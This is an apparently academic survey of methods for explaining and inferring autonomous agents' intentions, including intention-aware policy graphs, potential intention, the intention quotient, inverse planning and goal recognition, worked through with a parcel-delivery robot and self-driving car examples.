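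Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the commitment threshold as the explainee's scepticism. It does not measure how firmly the agent holds on to a goal, which they look for in the agent's recorded choices. Two receptionists with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 will disagree about whether the robot intends to deliver when it is at the start, although they have the same recordings and expect the same thing to happen.

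A high intention value also doesn't imply persistence. The robot that wanders at random around a closed building has a value of 1 for delivery, though it isn't committed to anything. Rao and Georgeff distinguish a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries. A determined thief who tries every week and always fails has an intention value of 0 for robbing the bank, the same as someone who stays at home. An observer could tell them apart by defining the desire as attempting a robbery, but she would have to think of this beforehand.

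Commitment matters most after a setback. Suppose a heavy door pushes the robot back from the corridor to the start. Its intention value falls from 0.95 to 0.57, so a receptionist with a threshold of 0.6 stops attributing the intention. A single-minded robot would keep the intention, because it has not delivered the parcel and still could.

An observer could test whether the robot is persistent by checking what it did after returning from the corridor to the start, which happened 79 times. At the beginning of a run, it headed for the corridor only about 57 per cent of the time. If it always did so after returning, this would suggest that it was sticking to an earlier choice. The policy graph cannot show this difference, because it combines all 1,079 visits to the start regardless of what happened earlier. The observer would need to add a predicate for whether the robot had already set out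 for the counter.

Rao and Georgeff also require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another, whereas desires may conflict. A low threshold can break this rule. With a threshold of 0.4, the observer would say at the start that the robot intends both to deliver and to recharge, although each run ends in only one of these. A threshold above 0.5 prevents this for any two mutually exclusive outcomes, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

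No threshold can separate what an agent intends from the inevitable side effects. In Rao and Georgeff's theory, someone can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this will inevitably hurt, without intending the pain. On a policy graph, if every filling hurts, the probability of pain is at least as high as the probability of a filling. An explainee who attributes an intention to have the filling must therefore also attribute an intention to be in pain, if anyone has proposed being in pain as a desire.

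### Agents that never stop

The parcel robot's values differ from state to state partly because its runs end at the dock. Suppose instead that it always returned from the dock to the start. The value at the dock would then equal the value at the start, and the equations would become:

- I(start) = 0.6 × I(corridor) + 0.4 × I(start)
- I(corridor) = 0.9 × I(counter) + 0.1 × I(start)
- I(counter) = 0.8 + 0.2 × I(corridor)

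The first equation makes the value at the start equal to the value at the corridor, and the second makes the value at the corridor equal to the value at the counter. The third then makes them all 1. The robot chooses with the same probabilities as before, but the observer now attributes the intention to deliver at every moment, even while the robot is driving to the dock. Both measures are 100 per cent at every threshold. If the robot also fetched a new parcel after each delivery, the value for recharging would be 1 everywhere too.

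The cause is again the missing time limit. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues noticed a related effect in an agent that acted at random. They put its high reliability down to states from which random actions eventually fulfil a desire.

The problem could be serious on the road. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* uses the same sum over all possible paths, and allows several actions to fulfil one desire, such as braking or stopping to let a pedestrian cross when there is a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead. A woman at the crosswalk wants to know whether the car will stop for her, but the sum also includes paths on which the car drives past her and stops for someone else at the next crosswalk.

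A limit on the number of steps solves this. If the robot that never stops has to deliver within three steps, including the handover, its values are 0.43 at the start, 0.72 in the corridor, 0.94 at the counter and 0 at the dock. The explainee would then have to choose a time limit as well as a threshold, and should hear both with the explanation, as in "It will probably deliver within three steps."

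### The traffic light and entropy

Researchers had already compared policy graphs by their entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the agent's next action and the next state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that measures based on intentions are better because they reflect which choices matter. They give the example of the imaginary agent at a traffic light, where the better discretiser keeps green separate and the worse one merges it with yellow.

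In their example, the light is yellow 50 per cent of the time, red 45 per cent and green 5 per cent. These probabilities give the following uncertainties about the agent's next action:

| Discretiser | Merged state | Separate state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Red or yellow: 1.22 bits, 95% of the time | Green: 0 bits, 5% of the time | 1.15 bits |
| Worse | Yellow or green: 0.44 bits, 55% of the time | Red: 1.58 bits, 45% of the time | 0.95 bits |

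Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report an entropy of 0.89 for the better discretiser and 0.71 for the worse, but these values do not match the probabilities they give. The 0.71 equals the contribution of the red state alone (0.45 × 1.58), so they may have left out the merged state. Correcting the values does not affect their argument, because the worse discretiser still has the lower entropy.

They expect the better discretiser to do better on the intention measures, but they give no figures. It does do better on a simple test of the desire to go up at green. The agent goes up on every visit to the green state when green is separate, but on only about 9 per cent of visits to the state that merges green with yellow.

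The intention values do not show this difference. The light keeps changing whatever the agent does, so in either graph the agent will eventually go up in the state that includes green. This makes the intention value 1 in every state, and both discretisers get perfect scores for interpretability and reliability. With a limit of one step, the value in the state that includes green would be 1 for the better discretiser and 0.09 for the worse. So the proposed replacement for entropy also needs a time limit to rank the two discretisers correctly.

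### Potential intention

An intention value can also be high because the environment makes the outcome easy. If the corridor sloped down to the counter and a clerk there took every parcel, the robot would deliver its parcel whatever it chose to do. Montese points out that the intention value mixes desirability with feasibility, because it multiplies the probability of the agent's choices, P(a|s), by the probability of their results, P(s'|s,a). An explainee cannot tell from a high value whether the agent favours the outcome, could hardly avoid it, or both. In 1991, Rao and Georgeff had already distinguished an agent's choice between actions from the environment's effect on how each action turns out.

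Montese's reply is to calculate a second number, the potential intention. This is the highest intention value the agent could attain from a state if it could choose all its actions until it fulfilled the desire. In the states in S_d, where the agent can perform the desired action at once, the potential intention is 1. Elsewhere, the observer replaces the agent's recorded choices with the best available action:

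PI_d(s) = max over a of Σ P(s' | s, a) × PI_d(s')

The meaning of the parcel robot's starting value of 0.57 depends on how much control the robot has over its route. If it can choose freely between the corridor and the dock, and nothing blocks its way, it could deliver every time. Its potential intention is then 1, and it is passing up many deliveries. If a building manager sends it to the dock four times in ten, whatever it tries to do, and the other steps are its own choices, its potential intention at the start is only 0.6. A value of 0.57 then means it is delivering nearly as often as it can. In that case, a receptionist with a threshold of 0.7 would never attribute the intention to the robot at the start, whatever it chose to do.

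The comparison could also show whether an agent gave up a goal or lost the chance to achieve it. In one of Montese's examples, a self-driving car about to change lanes brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. If the potential intention for changing lanes stayed high while the intention value fell, the car could still have changed lanes but chose not to. If both fell, the other vehicle had made the change difficult or impossible.

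*Towards Responsible AI* sets a stricter standard for agents with perfect knowledge of their environment. Such an agent shows evidence of intending a goal only if no other policy would give it a higher probability of reaching that goal. In other words, its intention value must equal the potential intention. The robot with the interfering manager would narrowly fail, because its intention value is 0.57 and the potential intention is 0.6.

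Even a perfect match may be weak evidence of the agent's motives. In the sloping corridor, both numbers are 1 whatever the robot's policy, even if it is trying to avoid the counter. An observer also needs to know how badly the agent could have done, which a related measure, the intention quotient, takes into account.

The potential intention is also harder to estimate than the intention value, because it depends on actions the agent may rarely take. If the robot tried a side door only once and happened to reach the counter, the graph would give that route a probability of 1, and the calculation would rank it best. The observer could ignore actions with only a few recordings, but she might then miss a better route. Montese describes the idea as ongoing work and reports no results from it.

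### Checking the forecasts on new runs

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate the expected intention probability from the same graph they use to attribute intentions, so if the graph is wrong about the agent, the reliability figure will be wrong too. An observer can test the figure on runs she did not use to build the graph.

Checking the graph's reliability against withheld runs would expose a robot whose behaviour depends on something the graph leaves out. If the parcel robot turns back from the corridor only after a failed delivery, the graph still gives a reliability of 97 per cent at a threshold of 0.6, but in the withheld runs the robot would fulfil the intention after only about 93 per cent of the moments at which the observer attributed it. The overall error is small, but a receptionist who had just watched the robot leave with her parcel would be relying on the forecast where it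 is least accurate.

The observer should also count the runs the attributions come from, because moments in the same run tend to share an outcome. If she set aside 200 runs, the robot would reach the corridor in about 120 of them. If it delivered in 114 of those, her estimate would be 95 per cent, but the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 90 to 98 per cent.

The withheld runs may also contain states that are missing from the graph. The measures leave these states out, because P(s) is 0 for any state the observer has not recorded. If the robot spent a tenth of its time in such states, the true share of time with an attributed intention could be up to a tenth lower than the graph indicates. She should therefore report the time spent in these states separately.

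## Answering what, how and why, before and after the action

A receptionist can use a policy graph and a commitment threshold to find out what the parcel robot intends to do, how it is likely to do it, and why it would take a particular action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues provide algorithms for answering all three questions. The answers share a vocabulary, so she can start with a short answer and then ask about any part she doesn't follow.

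### What the robot intends and how it will do it

To answer "What do you intend to do?", the algorithm looks up the intention values for the current state and lists every desire whose value is at least the threshold C. For example, a receptionist who asks at the start, with C set to 0.5, learns that the parcel robot intends to deliver.

There are two algorithms for answering "How do you plan to do it?" The simpler one compares all the states that followed the current state in the recordings and moves to the one with the highest intention value. It notes the action that led there and repeats the process until it reaches a state where the robot can fulfil the desire. At the start, the parcel robot's plan is to go to the corridor, go to the counter and hand over the parcel.

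This plan assumes the most favourable outcome of each action. The robot follows it without a detour in only 43 per cent of runs (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8). The answer also includes the intention value of each state along the way (0.95 for the corridor and 0.99 for the counter), which a listener could easily mistake for the plan's chance of success.

One lucky trip can distort the result, as with the potential intention. If the robot once got straight from the start to the counter through a side door, the plan would use that door again, because the counter has a higher value than the corridor. The algorithm also needs a rule for ties. If the robot never stops, every state has a value of 1 for delivery, and the plan could alternate between the start and the dock forever.

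Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give an example from the cooking game, in which an agent holding an empty dish stands in front of a pot of finished soup. Its intention value for serving is 0.505, and it plans to fill the dish, move right, move down and hand over the soup. In the plan, filling the dish raises the value to 0.82, but in their answer to the "why" question, the same action adds only 0.08, which would raise it to about 0.59. The best outcome is apparently much better than the average one. These figures need some caution because they list the same plan with identical values in their 2024 paper, for a different state in a graph with a simpler discretiser.

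The second "how" algorithm samples possible futures. It picks each next action and state at random, according to how often they occurred in the recordings. A sample succeeds if it reaches a state where the robot can fulfil the desire, and fails if the intention value drops below the threshold C. With C set to 0.6, about 90 per cent of samples from the corridor succeed, while the probability of a delivery is 95 per cent. The figures differ because a robot that turns back may still deliver later, and one that reaches the counter may leave without delivering. The failed samples give the receptionist examples of what could go wrong, which the first algorithm does not provide.

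### Why it takes an action

A desire can explain an action if the action makes the agent more likely to fulfil it. For each desire that reaches the threshold in the current state, the algorithm calculates how much the action changes the intention value on average:

Expected change = Σ P(s' | s, a) × I_d(s') − I_d(s)

Suppose the parcel robot always gets where it is heading when it leaves the start. Going to the corridor raises the value for delivery by 0.38, from 0.57 to 0.95, so delivery explains the action. Going to the dock lowers the value by 0.57, to 0.

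With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm finds no reason for going to the dock. Recharging would explain the action, but the algorithm excludes it because its value at the start is only 0.43. The robot goes to the dock on 40 per cent of its visits to the start, and each time the receptionist would learn only that the action was apparently unintentional.

Some actions make sense even though they will probably fail. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of playing a lottery for money. For such gambles, the algorithm reports the probability that the agent will end up in a state with at least as high an intention value, and the average value of those states. The explainee decides whether this is a good enough reason. If she accepts no desire as a reason, she treats the action as unintentional. This often happens with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which may still explore as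 they did during training.

A robot that stands still passes the gamble test with probability 1, because the test accepts states with an equal value. The explainee can detect this by checking whether the value has risen.

A less obvious weakness of the expected change is that, outside the states where the agent can fulfil the desire, the expected changes cancel out across the agent's usual actions, because the intention value is an average over those actions. At the start, for example, the weighted increase and decrease are equal, since 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.4 × 0.57. If the agent always takes the same action in such a state, the expected change is 0.

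Suppose the parcel robot always drives from the corridor towards the counter, and only a heavy door sends it back. The average value after this action is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.57, or 0.95, the same as before, so the algorithm can describe the action only as a gamble, with a 90 per cent chance of raising the value to 0.99. An agent's actions therefore seem to advance a goal less when it pursues that goal more consistently. This may be why, in the 2024 paper, an agent with a value of 0.82 for serving soup gains only about 0.01 by filling its dish.

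The formula also needs a special case for the action that fulfils the desire. When the parcel robot hands over its parcel, the run ends and the value for delivery becomes 0, so applying the formula literally would give a loss of 0.99. An observer can fix this by giving fulfilment a value of 1.

### Open questions and the ladder of intentions

People often ask why an agent did one thing and not another. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking "why" about both actions and comparing the answers. The receptionist would learn that the corridor makes a delivery more likely and the dock rules it out. But the recordings may contain little evidence about the other action. Even if the robot often took that action, the comparison may mislead, because the robot may choose it only in circumstances that the discretiser leaves out. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues conclude that a full answer seems to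 need a causal model, which predicts what would happen if someone made the agent act differently.

They also do not explain when an intention arises. Gimenez-Abalos would like to answer that an agent intends to serve soup once it has access to plates and a pot with soup in it. The intention value identifies which states have the intention, but not which of their features are responsible. An observer could list the predicates those states have in common, but some might have nothing to do with the agent's choices.

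The algorithms do not explain why the agent has a desire, or why it puts one ahead of another. Montese (2026) places these questions in a framework called the ladder of intentions, which divides an agent into levels, from its designer's intentions at the top to the action it carries out at the bottom. Each level contains the causes of the level below. The parcel robot can illustrate the three lowest levels.

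| Level | Why did it do this? | Why did it expect this to work? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did it enter the corridor? | Why did it expect the corridor to fit its plan? |
| Policy | Why was it following a plan that leads to the counter? | Why did it expect the plan to end in a delivery? |
| Priorities | Why did it choose to deliver before recharging? | Why did it expect this order to suit its priorities? |

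Intention-aware policy graphs address the second level, and Montese is working on the third. In her example of the self-driving car, the car at first intends both to change lanes and to stay safe, then puts safety first and brakes when another vehicle cuts in. She plans to map which of an agent's intentions conflict, which help each other and which are independent.

The questions in the right-hand column are hard to answer for an opaque agent. A policy graph records what usually happened after each action, which may differ from what the agent expected. If the robot keeps driving at a locked door, the graph will soon give that action a low chance of success, but the robot may have no record of its failures.

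### Volunteering an explanation

An observer can answer all three questions before the robot acts. "What" and "how" require only the current state. For "why", she also has to name an action, such as the one the robot usually takes in that state. After the action, she can repeat the calculation with the same numbers. If the heavy door has just pushed the robot back to the start, the reason for its attempt is still the 90 per cent chance it had of reaching the counter.

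The answers can also be quick, because an observer can calculate every intention value in advance. During a run, a computer then only has to simplify the current state and look up its values. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot the values in real time for people to watch. A receptionist with other work to do would rather be alerted when something relevant is about to happen, but the researchers do not specify what should trigger an alert.

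Such a system would first need a trigger for announcements, such as an intention value rising to the threshold. It should also consider whether the event matters to the listener. A woman on the kerb needs to know about a right turn into her path, but probably not about the robot's plan to recharge tonight.

The forecast also needs a time horizon, since otherwise it can go unfulfilled indefinitely and never be wrong. The listener needs this horizon in seconds, but a policy graph only counts transitions between states, so the observer would also have to record how long each transition takes.

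Finally, the system needs a rule for withdrawing a forecast. Suppose it announces a delivery whenever the parcel robot enters the corridor from the start, and withdraws the announcement if the robot comes back. Over the 1,000 recorded runs, it would make 647 announcements and withdraw 79. After about 47 of those withdrawals, the robot would set off for the corridor again, so the receptionist would hear the same announcement twice.

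If the system instead let each announcement stand until the robot reached the dock, it would make about 600 announcements and withdraw only about 32. But each time the robot returned to the start, the receptionist would be relying on a forecast whose probability had fallen to 57 per cent. The first rule suits someone who can easily change her plans, and the second suits someone who finds repeated announcements distracting.

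An announcement may also affect what happens next. If the receptionist clears the counter because she expects a parcel, the robot may become more likely to deliver it. An observer who built the graph before the announcements began would have to update it.

### One turn, four explanations

Other post hoc methods can explain the same decision in different ways. Suppose the delivery robot on the main street turns right at a corner with 15 per cent of its charge left, while the woman waits to cross the side street.

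| Method | Input | Access needed | Question it answers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | What the robot sensed at the corner | The ability to run its policy on altered inputs, or the inside of its network | Which inputs influenced the choice? | The listener has to guess the purpose |
| Hayes and Shah's conditions | Recorded states and actions, described by predicates | Observation of the robot | In which situations does it turn right? | The condition may only accompany the real cause |
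| Simulated counterfactuals | The situation and many simulated alternatives | A simulator, and the rewards the robot pursues | What does turning achieve, and which events led to it? | A wrong simulator gives wrong causes |
| Intention-aware policy graph | Recorded states and actions, and a list of desires | Observation of the robot | Which desire does turning help fulfil? | Nobody has proposed the real desire |

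Feature attribution divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. In one common method, SHAP, an analyst adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Suppose the robot turns right in 10 per cent of all situations, 30 per cent of those with a low battery, 40 per cent of those at this corner, and 90 per cent of those with both. The battery contributes 20 percentage points if the analyst adds it first and 50 if she adds it second, so its share is 35 points. The corner's share is the remaining 45 points of the 80-point increase. Saliency maps, a related technique, highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, such as the corner in the robot's camera view.

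Neither technique shows the woman what the robot is trying to achieve. It might be going to recharge, or to hand its parcel to another robot round the corner. Gimenez-Abalos also warns that even a clear explanation may be a confabulation by the method that produced it. Montese, citing surveys of explainable reinforcement learning from 2022 and 2025, reports that researchers have mostly explained single actions by showing how important each input was, and that fewer methods explain a whole policy.

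Hayes and Shah's method would give a condition, such as "It turns right when it is at the corner with less than 20 per cent charge." If the robot's battery only runs low in the evening, the condition "when it is at the corner in the evening" would fit the recordings equally well.

A third approach is to simulate what else could have happened. CEMA, a method presented in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), goes back to a moment before the action and simulates many ways events could have continued. The agent takes the action in some simulations and not in others.

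CEMA then compares the two groups to find the action's purpose. Suppose the delivery robot turns right in 70 of 100 simulations. In those, it loses an average of 1 point for running out of charge and 12 for late delivery, compared with 30 and 8 in the rest. Turning reduces the charge penalty by 29 points and increases the lateness penalty by 4, so the main purpose is to avoid running out of charge. To find outside causes, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that uses other agents' behaviour to predict whether the robot turns. If it turns mostly in simulations where a van blocks the main street, the van ranks high as a cause.

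Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on a self-driving car in four simulated traffic scenarios, and its explanations agreed with those of experts. In one scenario, a passenger sees on a display that the car is about to change lanes and asks why. CEMA's answer is that changing lanes will shorten the journey, because the vehicle ahead will slow down and turn right. CEMA can therefore also explain an action before it happens, if it has access to the car's plan. When the researchers raised the number of vehicles in this scenario to 20, there were 180 possible causes, most of them irrelevant, and CEMA still found the main ones.

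Its results also changed little when Gyevnar and colleagues made the predictions about other vehicles vaguer. This does not show what would happen if the predictions were confidently wrong. The simulations relied on the same planning system that drove the car. An outsider studying an opaque car would have to build a separate simulator, which might leave out something the car responds to.

In a study with 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as good ones written by other people. Those who had already read explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars. But people can like an explanation that is wrong, and more trust is an improvement only if the car is trustworthy. Gyevnar (2024), in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, accepts that CEMA still needs to match people's trust to what the system can do.

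Other researchers set out the possible causes beforehand. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* uses structural causal models, which specify how each variable depends on others. Gyevnar and colleagues avoided such models for traffic because including every relevant factor is hard and the model may need recalculating whenever the situation changes.

An intention-aware policy graph would show that turning right makes the robot more likely to recharge. Like CEMA, it gives a purpose for the action, but it requires neither a simulator nor the robot's rewards. However, someone has to identify recharging as a possible purpose beforehand.

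### Forecasts and hindsight

The main argument for proactive explanations is that they commit the observer to a prediction, which can fail. Once she has seen the robot turn, she can usually find a purpose that fits. Suppose she has five possible purposes in mind, and any given turn has an independent 50 per cent chance of serving each. At least one will fit about 97 per cent of turns (1 − 0.5⁵), even if the robot turns at random.

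A vague proactive explanation can avoid this test. "It will recharge at some point" will almost certainly come true, as will a forecast that lists every likely outcome. A correct forecast may also rest on the wrong reason. If the robot's battery runs low only in the evening, someone who thinks it turns right because of evening traffic will predict its turns just as well as someone who knows about the battery.

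A single failure doesn't refute a forecast that allows for failure. With a 95 per cent chance of delivering, the robot will still fail about one time in twenty. But if it failed in two of the first three runs, the 95 per cent figure would be hard to believe, because that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the figure were correct and the runs were independent. An observer should therefore keep count of her forecasts, including the ones she withdrew.

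Defenders of retrospective explanation can reply that it can be based on more evidence. At the corner, the observer might think the robot is probably going to recharge but may be avoiding roadworks. Ten minutes later, she can check whether it connected to the charging point and whether there were roadworks. She may also discover a purpose she hadn't considered. If the robot hit someone and nobody had predicted it, only a retrospective explanation would be available.

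Methods for explaining failures use this evidence. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* divides the effect of one decision on a failure between the reactions of other agents and the environment. After a collision, an investigator could estimate how much of the effect of the robot's turn came through a cyclist's swerve and how much through a wet road.

The reply is strong, but an observer with more evidence can still choose the explanation that happens to fit. Making a forecast guards against this because she settles on it before she knows the outcome. She can do the same with old recordings by stopping last week's video at the corner and writing down what she expects. Her explanation can then turn out wrong, just as it could if she were watching live. CEMA also restricts her choice because it ranks the causes by a fixed procedure.

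Another way to test a retrospective explanation is to use it. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) extracted explanations from the behaviour of teams of trained agents, then used them as strategies, which achieved 93 per cent of the original performance. This suggests that the explanations captured most of what made the teams successful, although a strategy can work well without matching the original agents' reasons.

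Only a proactive explanation can help the woman on the kerb avoid the robot. If the company that runs the robot stores each forecast with the time it was made, an investigator can also use the forecasts after an accident to compare the company's account of the turn with what its system was predicting a second beforehand.

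## Other methods of inferring an agent's goals

An observer can build a policy graph only after recording an agent many times. Someone who sees an unfamiliar delivery robot turn a corner has no such recordings, but can still consider where a sensible robot would be going if it turned there. Several methods formalize this reasoning as a calculation. Instead of recordings, they use a map of the surroundings, a list of possible goals and an assumption about how rationally the agent pursues them.

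### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what an agent did and works out which goal would best account for it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) as a model of how people interpret each other's actions. The probability of a goal g after some observed actions is:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Π P(a | s, g)

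P(g) is the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. The product covers every observed action a and the state s in which the agent took it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer scales the results to add up to 1.

The observer gets P(a | s, g) by assuming that the agent tends to choose actions that serve its goal well:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q_g(s, a))

Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s to an agent with goal g. For a navigating robot, this can be the negative of the distance it would still have to travel. β represents the agent's rationality. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always chooses the best action.

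Suppose the delivery robot reaches the corner. The charging point is two blocks away if it turns right and six if it drives on. The house is six blocks away if it turns right and four if it drives on. With β set to 1, the probabilities of a right turn are:

- P(right | recharge) = e⁻² ÷ (e⁻² + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.98
- P(right | house) = e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.12

If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, a right turn raises the probability of recharging to 89 per cent. If the robot recharges on only one trip in five, the same turn raises it to 67 per cent. The result also depends on β, the robot's assumed rationality, which someone who has never seen the robot has to guess. With equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1, the probability of recharging would be only 57 per cent.

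The result also depends on which goals are listed. Suppose the robot turns right and then drives past the charging point. If it wanted to recharge, this adds two blocks to its journey. If it wanted to reach the house, stopping would have wasted as much time as driving two blocks. With equal starting probabilities, recharging still comes out at 53 per cent. Under either goal, the combined probability of the two moves is only 10 to 12 per cent, so both explain the route badly, but scaling the results to 100 per cent hides this. The robot may be visiting a second customer who is not on the list. In a policy graph, the values of different desires do not have to add up to 1, so an observer may find that none of them reaches her threshold.

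A robot could also apply this kind of inference to itself. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an estimate of how an observer interprets its intentions. The paper treats explanations as a complement to behaviour that the observer would otherwise misread. A robot could use such an estimate to decide when to volunteer an explanation. If it turned right to visit a second customer, it could infer that the woman would expect it to recharge, and tell her that it was going to the customer instead.

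### Goal recognition as planning

Inverse planning needs the value of every relevant action for every goal, which is hard to calculate in a large environment. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), avoided this by using planners, programs that search for a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in the right order, and the cheapest plan that does not. If c is the cost of a plan, then:

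P(O | g) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [c(g, not O) − c(g, O)]))

For recharging, a plan with the right turn is two blocks long and a plan without it is six, so the turn saves four blocks. For the house, the turn adds two blocks. The formula gives 0.98 for recharging and 0.12 for the house, the same values as inverse planning, because the robot made a single choice between two actions.

The results can differ from those of inverse planning over a longer route. If the robot turns right and passes the charging point, the shortest plan for recharging that includes both moves is four blocks long, compared with two without them. For the house, the lengths are six and four. The moves add two blocks in either case, so with equal starting probabilities each goal gets 50 per cent, whereas inverse planning gave recharging 53 per cent.

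The method also works when the observer has missed some actions, because a plan only has to include the ones she saw. But she must compare plans by the same measure the agent uses. If the robot learned to prefer well-lit streets and she counts only distance, she may take a habitual detour as a sign that it is heading somewhere else. A policy graph built from the recordings would include this habit, even if nobody understood it.

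Calling a planner repeatedly can be slow. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, timed a planner-based recogniser on eight sets of standard problems. Including explanations, it took an average of about 0.14 seconds per problem in the fastest set and 222 seconds in the slowest. A pedestrian waiting on the kerb has only a few seconds, but an observer with a policy graph can calculate all the values beforehand.

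### Explaining a recognised goal

A goal recogniser might predict that the robot is probably going to recharge, but the woman may want to know why she should believe it. To learn how people justify such predictions, Alshehri and colleagues first analysed 864 explanations of play in two video games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the strategy game StarCraft. People often cited one revealing move, which the researchers call an observational marker. For example, a player had moved above a box, so it was probably going to push the box down.

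Their method finds these markers by weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly observations favour one hypothesis over another. If a predicted goal g and a rival g' were equally likely at the outset, the weight is:

woe(g / g') = log [P(g | O) ÷ P(g' | O)]

O contains every action up to and including the one the method is scoring. A weight of 0 favours neither goal. For the robot's right turn, the weight for recharging over the house is log(0.89 ÷ 0.11), or about 2.1.

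The method answers "Why this goal?" by citing the action with the highest weight. It answers "Why not the other goal?" by citing the action with the lowest weight and using a planner to work out what the agent would have done at that point if it had been pursuing the other goal. The woman might hear, "It turned right at the corner. If it had been going to the house, it would have driven on." This explanation comes after the turn but before the recharging it predicts.

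One drawback of the weights is that each includes the evidence from all earlier actions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a grid and the weights of its last four moves are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85. The method cites the last move to explain the predicted goal. But the weight rose by 0.28 at the first of these moves and by only 0.16 at the last, so the first did more to separate the two goals. The last move also helped rule out a third goal, so citing it is reasonable here, but generally, when the evidence keeps favoring the same goal, the method cites the most recent action.

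This happened in one of the Sokoban puzzles, where the method ranked the last seven of eight moves in reverse order, with the eighth at the top and the second at the bottom. Human annotators chose the second and seventh moves.

Over 15 puzzles, the method's explanations fully matched those of three student annotators on 11 of the "why" questions and 14 of the "why not" questions. When Alshehri and colleagues later showed the annotators the puzzles where the explanations differed, all three preferred the method's explanations to the ones they had agreed on.

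In a second study, 65 people watched six clips of Sokoban and predicted the player's goal with the recogniser's help. The 32 who also received explanations predicted better than the 33 who did not. If explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.03). The group that received explanations also rated the system as more reliable and safer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they felt in it or how predictable they found it (p = 0.10 and 0.18).

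In the third study, 280 participants monitored ships for illegal activity. In eight scenarios, they estimated which of three ports a ship was heading for and whether the coast guard should intercept it. One group worked unaided and another saw the recogniser's predictions. A third group also saw the observations that supported each prediction, and a fourth saw these observations and what the ship would have done if it had been going elsewhere.

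People who saw predictions without explanations estimated the destination less accurately than people who worked unaided (p = 0.002). People who saw the full explanations were more accurate than those who saw only predictions (p < 0.001), but not significantly more accurate than those who worked unaided (p = 0.1). The explanations' clearest benefit was therefore to reverse the loss of accuracy that unexplained predictions caused.

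Showing people only the supporting observations made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. Also telling them what the ship would otherwise have done reduced this tendency. Neither kind of explanation helped people decide whether to send the coast guard (p = 0.98), and both slowed them down. Even so, the full explanations increased trust on all four measures.

More recent work gives people evidence against a prediction as well as for it. In *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, da Silva Ferreira Junior, Zukerman and colleagues add evidence against the recogniser's prediction where warranted. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) present evidence for and against people's own judgements instead of defending a recommendation. They report that this improved accuracy,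 efficiency and reliance compared with two other approaches in another ship-monitoring study.

### The intention quotient

A robot may be very likely to deliver a parcel simply because delivery is easy. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) account for this in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* by comparing the agent's probability of reaching an outcome with the lowest and highest probabilities any policy could achieve.

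They start from a complete model of the environment, which specifies the probability of every result of every action. From this model and the agent's policy, a program calculates the agent's probability of reaching the outcome from state s, written P(s), and the lowest and highest possible values, P_min(s) and P_max(s). The intention quotient is:

ρ(s) = [P(s) − P_min(s)] ÷ [P_max(s) − P_min(s)]

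The quotient is 0 if the agent does as little as possible to bring about the outcome and 1 if it does as much as possible. The denominator, the scope of agency, measures how much influence the agent has. P_max corresponds to the potential intention, and the quotient also uses the lowest probability.

The parcel robot's probability of delivering from the start is about 0.57. The quotient shows how much an observer's interpretation of this figure should vary between buildings.

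| Situation | Lowest | Robot | Highest | Scope of agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot chooses its route freely | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| A manager sends it to the dock four times in ten | 0 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| A clerk fetches half the parcels, whatever the robot does | 0.5 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The quotient of 0.95 with the interfering manager is good evidence of purpose. The robot contributes very little when the clerk helps. If the clerk took every parcel whatever the robot did, the lowest and highest probabilities would both be 1, so the quotient would be 0 divided by 0 and the observer could conclude nothing about the robot's purpose.

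Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intention if the quotient reaches an upper threshold, and evidence against it if the quotient falls to a lower one. They reach no verdict if the quotient is between the two or the agent has too little influence. To judge a sequence of states, they average the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and an investigator examines three moments before the collision. The quotients for hitting the pedestrian are 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the scopes of agency are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. Weighting the quotients by scope of agency lowers their average from 0.43 to 0.17, because the car could barely affect the outcome by the third moment.

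If the evidence is inconclusive, the investigator can examine similar scenarios, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier. She also has to decide which policies to include in the comparison. The researchers leave out cars that drive unreasonably slowly. A car that never moved would never hit anyone, so including such cars could lower P_min and make an ordinary driver look more intent on a collision.

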